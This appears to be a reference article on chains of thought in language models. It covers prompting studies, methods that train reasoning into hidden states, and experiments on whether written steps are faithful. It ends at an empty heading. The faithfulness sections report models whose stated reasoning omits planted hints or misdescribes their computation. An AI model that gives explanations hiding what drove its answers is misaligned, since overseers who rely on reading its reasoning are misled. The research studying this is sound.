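# Written chains of thought and trained-in reasoning in language models: can training replace explicit rationales?

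## What a written rationale is and what training could put in its place

A chain of thought, also called a rationale, is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before it gives an answer. In 2022 researchers found that large models solved many more arithmetic problems when the prompt contained an example of worked steps or an instruction to write them, and developers have since trained their leading models to write steps routinely. Writing the steps delays the answer. The steps also read like an explanation of the answer, though they may not be one. Researchers have studied what the steps do and whether training can give a model the same accuracy without them.

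### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it, and a further calculation then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that a layer outputs at each position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one. The full run from the input to one next token is called a forward pass.

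*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two models, the larger of which has 61 layers, hidden states of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At one pass through the layers per token, a 500-token answer takes 500 passes.

After each pass, the new token is added to the input and the next pass begins. Later passes can use earlier computation through attention or through the written token. Attention gives a new position access to hidden states at earlier positions, but only from lower layers, so layer 30 can use what layer 29 computed a few tokens ago but not what layer 50 computed. The written token is the only way for the last layer's result to return to the first layer, where the model can process it further.

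A token can hold far less information than a hidden state. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives about 15 bits for a token and about 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers. These are storage sizes, and a model may not use all of the larger space, but the difference explains why some researchers want to pass hidden states forward instead of words.

### One multiplication, with and without steps

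A model that writes its steps might work out 23 × 47 by writing 23 × 7 = 161, then 23 × 40 = 920, then the sum, 1081. The numbers 161 and 920 are already in its input when it writes 1081, so only one addition remains.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) explain how to compute each digit of a product. Each column's total is the sum of every product of two digits that falls in that column, plus the carry from the column to the right. The last digit of the total is the digit of the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 23 × 47, the units column gives 3 × 7 = 21, so the digit is 1 and the carry is 2. The tens column gives 2 × 7 + 3 × 4 + 2 = 28, so the digit is 8 and the carry is 2. The hundreds column gives 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry of 1 becomes the first digit of the answer, 1081. A model that answers at once has to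 do all of this inside its layers before the first digit appears.

The leading 1 therefore depends on every digit in the question. If 47 is changed to 43, the carry into the hundreds falls from 2 to 1 and the product becomes 989, which starts with 9. Models normally write numbers from left to right, so the digit that depends on the longest chain of carries comes first. Bai and colleagues made the task easier by having their models write the lowest digit first, but with ordinary training the models still failed on the middle digits of four-digit multiplications.

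There are only 8,100 ways to pair two two-digit numbers, so a large model may have memorised the answer to 23 × 47. Four-digit numbers allow 81 million pairs, too many for the small models in such experiments to store. Bai and colleagues examined a two-layer model that had learnt to multiply four-digit numbers without writing steps, and found the partial products inside it. The first layer combined pairs of digits and left the results in hidden states at various positions, and the second layer collected the ones needed for each digit of the answer. Producing intermediate results in hidden states without writing them as text is called latent reasoning.

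Written steps divide a computation into smaller pieces, but the model's layers still have to compute each piece, and a piece can still be too large. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) gives an example with 983 × 43. A very small model split the problem into six partial products, from 900 × 40 down to 3 × 3, and got them right. It then had to add all six in one step, because the format of its training examples left no room for running totals, and it wrote 43992 instead of 42269.

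### Better answers and true explanations

Evidence about whether written steps improve a model's answer does not settle whether those steps describe how the model computed it.

Accuracy is the easier thing to measure. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has a short mode that skips the long reasoning text and a "High" mode that includes it. On the February 2026 problems of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, it scored 31.7% in the short mode and 94.0% in the High mode. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam that draws more on knowledge, the scores were 82.9% and 87.1%. The mathematics prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the comparison is between brief and long working. DeepSeek also trained the two modes differently. The 62-point difference in mathematics is hard to attribute to anything but the longer text and the training that goes with it.

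The second question is about faithfulness, the degree to which the written steps reflect what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts steps as faithful only if they are sound, the answer depends on them, and they leave out no relevant cause. Suppose a model writes 161 and 920, and an experimenter changes the 161 to 171 before the model adds them. If the model still answers 1081, it did not get the answer from the written steps.

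Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows that a model's description of its reasoning can differ greatly from its computation. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without written steps. One path through the layers estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. It gave that description after the answer, so the description could not have helped produce it. A chain of thought written before the answer might be more accurate, and in the same work it sometimes was. When the model wrote out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, in its hidden states. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no trace of a calculation. Anthropic adds that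 its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

The two questions are easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) accepts that some chains are unfaithful but objects to one common test that plants a hint in the question and checks whether the steps mention it. Steps that leave something out may still be accurate in what they include.

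Even a clear gain in accuracy doesn't establish its cause. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three candidates: the content of the text, the hidden states behind it, and the extra serial computation from more forward passes. For 23 × 47, the model may read 161 and 920 back from the text and add them. It may have worked out most of the answer in its hidden states, with the text as a partial record. Or it may have needed only the additional passes. Wang favours the hidden states as a working assumption, but grants that most experiments change all three things at once. The distinction matters for training because a model that no longer writes the text needs another place to store partial results if the gain comes from the text's content, whereas almost any words would do if it comes from extra computation.

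### Three things training can do with the steps

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and can then train it further in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as problems with worked solutions. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's output, or sometimes the teacher's hidden states. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes attempts like the highly rated ones more likely. A developer can use all of these methods on one model. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek fine-tuned specialist models for separate subjects, improved them with reinforcement learning, and distilled more than ten of them into a single student.

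With these tools, training can do three different things to a written rationale.

Training can make a model write out its steps without being told to. If a user types only 23 × 47, the model writes the partial products 161 and 920 before answering. DeepSeek trained its models to put this reasoning between special markers, and used different length penalties to produce modes that reason briefly or at length. Such training makes the instruction in the prompt unnecessary, but the model still writes the rationale and takes time to do so.

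Internalisation is training that starts with written steps and then takes them away, so that the model later answers correctly without them. In the version Bai and colleagues used, each round removes a fixed number of tokens from the start of the working in the training examples. In a simplified form, the example for 23 × 47 would first contain 161, 920 and 1081, then 920 and 1081, and finally only 1081. The finished model has the same layers as before and writes no extra tokens, so it must compute any partial products it still uses in the forward passes that remain.

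**Training can replace the text with computation inside the model.** In one design, the model feeds a hidden state back as its next input instead of writing a token. This vector is called a continuous thought. Zhu and colleagues describe the change as leaving out the decoding step, in which an ordinary model turns its hidden state into a word. In another design, the looped transformer, the model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Both designs add computation without adding words. The 161 would exist only as a pattern of numbers in a vector, and a reader would need special tools to find it.

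Speed is a large part of the reason to replace written steps with training. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained small models to multiply five-digit numbers with written steps, which typically took 75 tokens per problem. A model that wrote these steps answered at 14% of the speed of one that gave the product directly. Their method, which writes no steps, ran at 73% of the direct model's speed. It also leaves no steps for a person to check, which Deng and colleagues list as a limitation.

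### The share of the gap closed

To judge whether a method can stand in for written steps, it helps to know three accuracies for the same task: without steps, with the method, and with full written steps. The share of the gap closed combines them:

share = (accuracy with the method − accuracy without steps) ÷ (accuracy with written steps − accuracy without steps)

A share of 0% means the method is only as accurate as answering directly, and 100% means it is as accurate as writing out the steps. The share is negative if the method lowers accuracy and exceeds 100% if the method beats written steps. The share is this reference's own calculation from the studies' published accuracies.

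All three numbers come from experiments by Deng and colleagues on two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The Small version has 12 layers and the Medium has 24. Their method distils the hidden states of a teacher model that writes out its steps into a system that answers directly. It removes the text but adds a network to predict the teacher's hidden states, so it falls between removal and replacement. The word problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions.

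| Model and task | No steps | Deng and colleagues' method | Written steps | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 4-digit multiplication | 29% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Medium, 4-digit multiplication | 76% | 96% | 100% | 83% |
| Small, 5-digit multiplication | 1% | 10% | 100% | 9% |
| Medium, 5-digit multiplication | 2% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Small, word problems | 13% | 20% | 41% | 25% |
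| Medium, word problems | 17% | 22% | 44% | 19% |

The method nearly replaced written steps for the larger model's multiplication but fell far short for word problems. There are reasons to be cautious about the shares in the table. On four-digit multiplication, the two models ended within a point of each other, but their shares differ by 13 points because Medium was much better to begin with. On word problems, Medium was more accurate but has the lower share. Rounding also matters when the gap is small. Accuracies are published to the nearest point, so the 19% in the last row could be anything from 15% to 22%.

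Comparing results between studies requires even more care, because "no steps" can mean different things. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned their baseline models to answer directly, using the same enlarged set of problems. A study that only tells a model to skip its usual working may record a lower baseline score, which would make a method tested against it seem to close more of the gap.

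## The prompting experiments on arithmetic and commonsense questions

Researchers first got language models to write out steps by training them. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on addition problems with the long addition written out in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, and then the answer, 86. The scratchpad lets the model use more computation on harder problems and store partial results.

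The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained to add numbers of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learnt to add with the scratchpad, but even the largest failed without it. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size.

Nye and colleagues also tested written steps without any training. They put four solved examples in the prompt of a model with 137 billion parameters and asked it to evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 8.8% right when the examples showed only answers, and 20.1% when they also showed the value of each term. Written steps lowered accuracy in another experiment, in which the researchers trained a model of about the same size to predict the output of real Python programs, using only 374 programming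 tasks. That model scored 10% when it answered directly and 5% when it first wrote out the variables after each line.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, relied on the prompt alone. The usual method at the time was to show a model several questions with their answers and then a new question. Wei and colleagues added working to each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer includes the steps that 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model's answer was 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it produced 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9.

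They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five collections of mathematics problems. The models were GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google, and had from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. Two of the commonsense collections were CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as the density of a pear when the question is whether a pear would sink in water.

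The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with bare answers in the examples and then with worked steps.

| Model and parameters | GSM8K | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 50.0 | 19.0 → 24.0 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 → 4.1 | 55.6 → 53.5 | 19.8 → 24.9 |
| UL2, 20 billion | 4.1 → 4.4 | 59.0 → 53.3 | 34.2 → 51.4 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 → 29.9 | 58.4 → 63.4 | 65.4 → 68.1 |
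| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 → 14.3 | 62.4 → 65.4 | 53.6 → 57.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 → 46.9 | 65.9 → 65.4 | 79.5 → 73.5 |
| Codex, size not given | 19.7 → 63.1 | 67.1 → 73.2 | 82.3 → 77.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 → 56.9 | 68.6 → 77.8 | 78.1 → 79.9 |

On GSM8K, prompting with written steps roughly tripled the accuracy of Codex and of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. The largest PaLM passed the previous best score of 55%, which came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second model that checked its answers. The gain was greatest on problems that take several operations. PaLM scored 94.1% on one-operation problems with or without written steps, but the steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-operation problems.

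The commonsense results were uneven. The largest PaLM gained about 9 points on StrategyQA (7 using the 75.6% given in the paper's main text) and under 2 on CommonsenseQA, where GPT-3 lost 6 and Codex lost 4. Writing out steps helped more on two commonsense tasks that are close to following a procedure. PaLM rose from 49.0% to 65.3% on working out dates, and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, which mostly means checking that the player and the action belong to the same sport.

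Wei and colleagues concluded that writing out steps helps only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, since smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. In their own results, however, the threshold was lower for PaLM, whose GSM8K score already tripled with written steps at 62 billion parameters. The threshold has since fallen further, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to better methods and to fine-tuning on chains of thought.

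They also read a sample of LaMDA's written solutions to GSM8K problems. Of 50 solutions with the right answer, all but one or two had sound reasoning. Of 50 with a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, with a slip in calculation or a missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. Arithmetic slips caused only a small share of the strongest models' errors. When an external calculator redid the calculations in PaLM's solutions, its score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

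### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues tested three other explanations for the gain by changing what the model wrote before or after its answer. The figures below are for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are collections of mostly easier word problems.

| What the examples show | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
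| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

Written steps lead the model to write down the right equation, which accounts for much of their benefit on easier problems but not on GSM8K. Writing only an equation before the answer gave 78% of the gain from full steps on SVAMP, 89% on ASDiv and 47% on MAWPS, but no gain on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. Asked for an equation alone, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. With full steps, it first found 5 points for the second period and then a total of 9.

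A model that writes steps also runs more forward passes before it answers. To test whether the extra passes alone improve accuracy, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead, one for each character of the equation that the problem needed. Accuracy stayed at or slightly below the level of direct answers, so extra passes alone do not explain the gain in a model that has never trained on dots. However, the dots matched the length of an equation, not a full rationale, and a model may need training to use such filler tokens. Later experiments provided that training. The test also cannot separate the effect of the written steps' content from the effect of the hidden states that the model computes while writing them.

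The gain from worked examples depends on the model writing its steps before the answer, where the answer can use them. When the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, accuracy on GSM8K fell back to the level of direct answers. On a task of joining the last letters of two words, it fell from 77.5% to zero. If the examples helped only by making the model draw on relevant knowledge, the order should not have mattered.

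### A single instruction in place of examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step." A second prompt repeated the model's reasoning and ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that the model would finish with a usable answer.

With the sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 78.7% on MultiArith, up from 17.7%, and 40.7% on GSM8K, up from 10.4%. Eight worked examples did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but examples that gave only the answers reached 15.6% on GSM8K. Adding worked steps to the examples therefore improved GSM8K accuracy by 33 points, only slightly more than the 30 points gained from the sentence, which doesn't show the model how to solve any problem.

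The wording of the added phrase mattered when it changed whether the model reasoned. On MultiArith, accuracy was 57.5% with "Let's think", 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" The last two scores were close to the accuracy with no added phrase.

The sentence did not help on commonsense questions. The score on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model sometimes argued for several options without choosing one. On StrategyQA, when the prompt asked for the answer with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. A different phrase gave 12.7% without steps and 54.8% with them, but the low score was caused by the phrase.

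### Examples with invalid reasoning

If one sentence can produce most of the improvement that eight examples do, little of the model's reasoning may come from the examples. Two groups tested this by putting errors into the examples.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, kept the form of the working but made its content wrong, with equations such as 5 + 3 = 7. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, went further and wrote reasoning that does not lead to the answer. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid working is 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

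| Study, model and task | No steps | Invalid steps | Valid steps | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), GSM8K | 15.4% | 39.5% | 48.5% | 73% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), GSM8K | 15.2% | 51.5% | 54.5% | 92% |
| Wang and colleagues, Flan-PaLM, GSM8K | 21.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 101% |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, PaLM 62B, GSM8K | 10.1% | 24.4% | 27.4% | 83% |
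| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, PaLM 62B, dates | 31.6% | 44.8% | 45.2% | 97% |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, PaLM 62B, sport | 71.1% | 46.0% | 93.7% | −111% |

Wang and colleagues report that models kept 80 to 90% of their performance when the examples contained invalid reasoning, a figure that compares the score with invalid steps to the score with valid ones. Text-davinci-002 kept 73% of the improvement that valid steps bring, so valid reasoning in the examples contributed something. It contributed less in models with more relevant training. The effect was small in text-davinci-003 and absent in Flan-PaLM, which Google had fine-tuned on chains of thought for the same kinds of task.

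When text-davinci-002 reached a right answer after seeing examples with invalid reasoning, its own reasoning was almost always valid. It did follow the examples in other ways. When the examples' reasoning used numbers and subjects unrelated to their questions, the model began to write about unrelated things too, and its score fell to 11.0%, lower than when it answered directly. When the examples' steps were scrambled, it scored 23.1%. The model apparently learned from the examples to write steps that were in order and about the question, and relied on its earlier training for the arithmetic and logic.

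The sport task is an exception. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh swapped the sports in the examples so that the facts no longer supported the verdicts, and accuracy fell to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. The goal of a word problem is clear from its text, but it is less obvious that "plausible" means "both belong to the same sport", so the model probably had to learn that rule from the examples. What a model learns from an example therefore depends on how much of the task it has already learned.

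These experiments changed the steps in the examples, but the model could still write better ones in its answer. They did not test the effect of changing the steps the model itself wrote.

### Where the gains are

By 2024 many researchers used chains of thought for all kinds of reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether the evidence supported this. They searched the 2024 papers of three conferences and found 110 that compared written steps with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points in symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, average accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them.

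They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, because published comparisons may favour tasks on which steps work. Gains from steps reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On CommonsenseQA and other tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading, steps made little or no difference. The uneven commonsense results of 2022 were therefore typical. The number of facts in a question does not explain the pattern, since steps brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, where models must combine several facts.

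The broad exam MMLU has questions of both kinds. As much as 95% of the gain from written steps there came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Sprague and colleagues then separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan. Written steps helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and a conventional solver program did that better than the model. The model's written arithmetic is therefore less useful to someone who has such a solver. A replacement for written steps would mostly have to compute intermediate results reliably.

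### What the instruction adds to current models

The models in all of these experiments mostly answered at once unless a prompt led them to reason first. Developers have since trained models on large amounts of worked reasoning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the example of Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, which writes a complete solution when given only the problem. Instructing such a model to reason step by step is therefore redundant.

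Worked examples can even make a model's reasoning worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a reasoning model that was shown how to split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18. The next problem also used the digits 1 to 8 but asked about divisibility by 22. The model reused the sums of 18 and ignored what divisibility requires.

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. It cites Meincke and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that the instruction still helps models without special training in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but has a negligible effect on dedicated reasoning models. Ariel and colleagues suspected that such comparisons understate what steps contribute, because many models write steps even when a prompt asks only for the answer.

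They therefore obtained direct answers in two ways. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the start of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. They tested 29 models with up to 35 billion parameters, with any reasoning mode switched off. On average, 43% of the requested answers on GSM8K ran past 16 tokens, and about 63% of those long answers contained a real reasoning step. When told not to show working under any circumstances, the models still gave long answers a third of the time.

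The effect was large in Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from the Chinese company Alibaba and the most accurate of the 36 models tested. When its reasoning mode was off, telling it to think step by step produced the following gains.

| Test | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
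| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |

On MATH-500, the instruction adds 2.7 points, while being able to write before answering adds about 16. When asked for a bare answer, Qwen4-Max still wrote a long one to 79% of the questions, which recovered 83% of the gap between forced answers and full steps. The instruction has become less useful mostly because models no longer need it. Steps add little on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The median gain there was 0.7 points, consistent with what Sprague and colleagues had found for tasks without calculation.

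The choice of baseline also affects the old claim that larger models gain more from a written chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues compared eight series of models, each from one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series against requested answers but in only four against forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series against requested answers and in all eight against forced ones. The 2022 results are probably less affected, because Wei and colleagues put eight questions with bare answers in the baseline prompt. When Ariel and colleagues did the same with five questions, the share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

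A forced answer is not a perfect baseline either, since starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how it answers. But it is becoming harder to avoid, because the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. To get a direct answer from them, an evaluator has to ask for one or begin writing it. If the model reasons anyway, the score "without steps" includes some of the benefit of steps, and the gap that a new training method has to close looks smaller than it is.

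## Tests of whether the written steps explain the answer

Written steps raise accuracy on problems that need calculation, but this gain does not establish that the steps show how the model reached its answer, because something missing from the text may also have affected it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. Information can pass through the written steps, or it can bypass them because the model can still attend to the question when it produces the answer. For example, a model could work out from the question that 23 × 47 is 1081 and then write 161, 920 and 1081. The steps would be correct and would agree with the answer, but the answer would not depend on them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether the answer depends on the steps just by reading a consistent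 chain. An experimenter has to change something and see whether the answer changes, or look inside the model.

### Planting a hint

In one kind of test, the model answers a question with and without a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer switches to that option when the hint is added, the hint influenced the answer, and the experimenter checks whether the written steps mention the hint.

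Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023, reordering the options in a prompt's solved examples so that the right choice was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

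Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a visible grading program. Barez and colleagues report that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

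These rates vary among reasoning models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted the same six kinds of hint in 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 models with downloadable weights. When a hint influenced the answer, the share of chains that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also depends on how acknowledgements are classified, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

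A missing hint shows that the written steps are incomplete, but the steps may still have affected the answer. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for option B, that argument may determine the answer even though it never mentions the professor.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tests this possibility on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models did badly by the usual standard, because at least 80% of the chains omitted a hint that had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced each of those chains with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so some chains that omitted the hint still affected the answer. In most settings, though, most answers stayed the same. A separate analysis found that part of a hint's influence can pass through the written steps even when they do not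 mention the hint.

They also asked the models for many chains per question, expecting that with more attempts a model would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 chains for nearly 90% of questions. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares. But 16 chains would include a mention 89% of the time even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, so a person who read one chain could still usually miss it.

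### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

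In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of the population with at least four. The model's own steps gave 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%, which was one of the options. When the experimenters changed the 24% to 20% in those steps, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. On this question, the model followed the altered steps even though the question still gave the correct figure of 24%.

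The table gives accuracy without and with steps, followed by two scores for how much the answer depended on the steps. A score of 0 means the change to the steps never affected the answer, and higher scores mean more dependence.

| Questions | No steps | Full steps | Dependence, steps cut short | Dependence, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
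| MMLU (broad exam) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In these results, the change in accuracy from adding steps did not reliably show how much the answers depended on them. Steps raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet its answers depended on them more than those for any other dataset except AQuA. On HellaSwag, the steps lowered accuracy by five points, so they clearly influenced the answers.

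The low scores at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time with or without steps, so its two answers could differ on at most 8% of questions, however closely it followed the steps. When the answer did not change, the model may have ignored its steps, or it may have used them and reached the same answer it would have given without them.

Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the steps without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed on almost all the tasks, which is evidence against useful information being hidden in the original wording.

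The experimenters then measured how often writing steps changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, whose difficulty they could control, larger models depended on the steps less, and every model depended on them more as the problems got harder. This suggests that a model relies on written steps for what it cannot compute without them.

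Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at difficulty. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in several steps. They then changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Error ignored | Error openly corrected | Error led to a wrong answer |
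|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the reliable one, since two people who checked a sample of 500 continuations always agreed on whether an error had led to a wrong answer. Another language model sorted the continuations, and how many errors it counted as ignored rather than corrected varied widely with the wording of its instructions.

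On GSM8K, written steps raise accuracy by tens of points in many models, so Jia and Mu's conclusion that the steps are decorative on easy problems, and that the model ignores them, is too strong there. A model that finds 171 in its working where 161 should be can recalculate 23 × 7 from the question in a single pass. It may be able to repair any one step this way and still be unable to do all of them at once. Models also make and repair such errors without an experimenter's help. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct 13 without mentioning the change.

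The comparison between GSM8K and the other sets is also confounded by the kind of error, because the GSM8K errors were wrong numbers and the others were false statements. Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations and found that false statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of GSM8K cases, while wrong numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on BBH's multistep arithmetic. They attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to difficulty. But their figures suggest that the kind of error matters too, since false statements caused wrong answers only 19% to 24% of the time on BBH's three calculation tasks.

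The position of the error may also matter. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupted steps at different points in correct solutions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, in an experiment of this kind, a step's influence vanished 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. By then the earlier text may already contain everything the answer needs.

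If altering the written steps changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model used them, but it doesn't show that they describe everything the model did. Lanham and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that they had no separate way to see the model's internal reasoning.

### Tracing the computation

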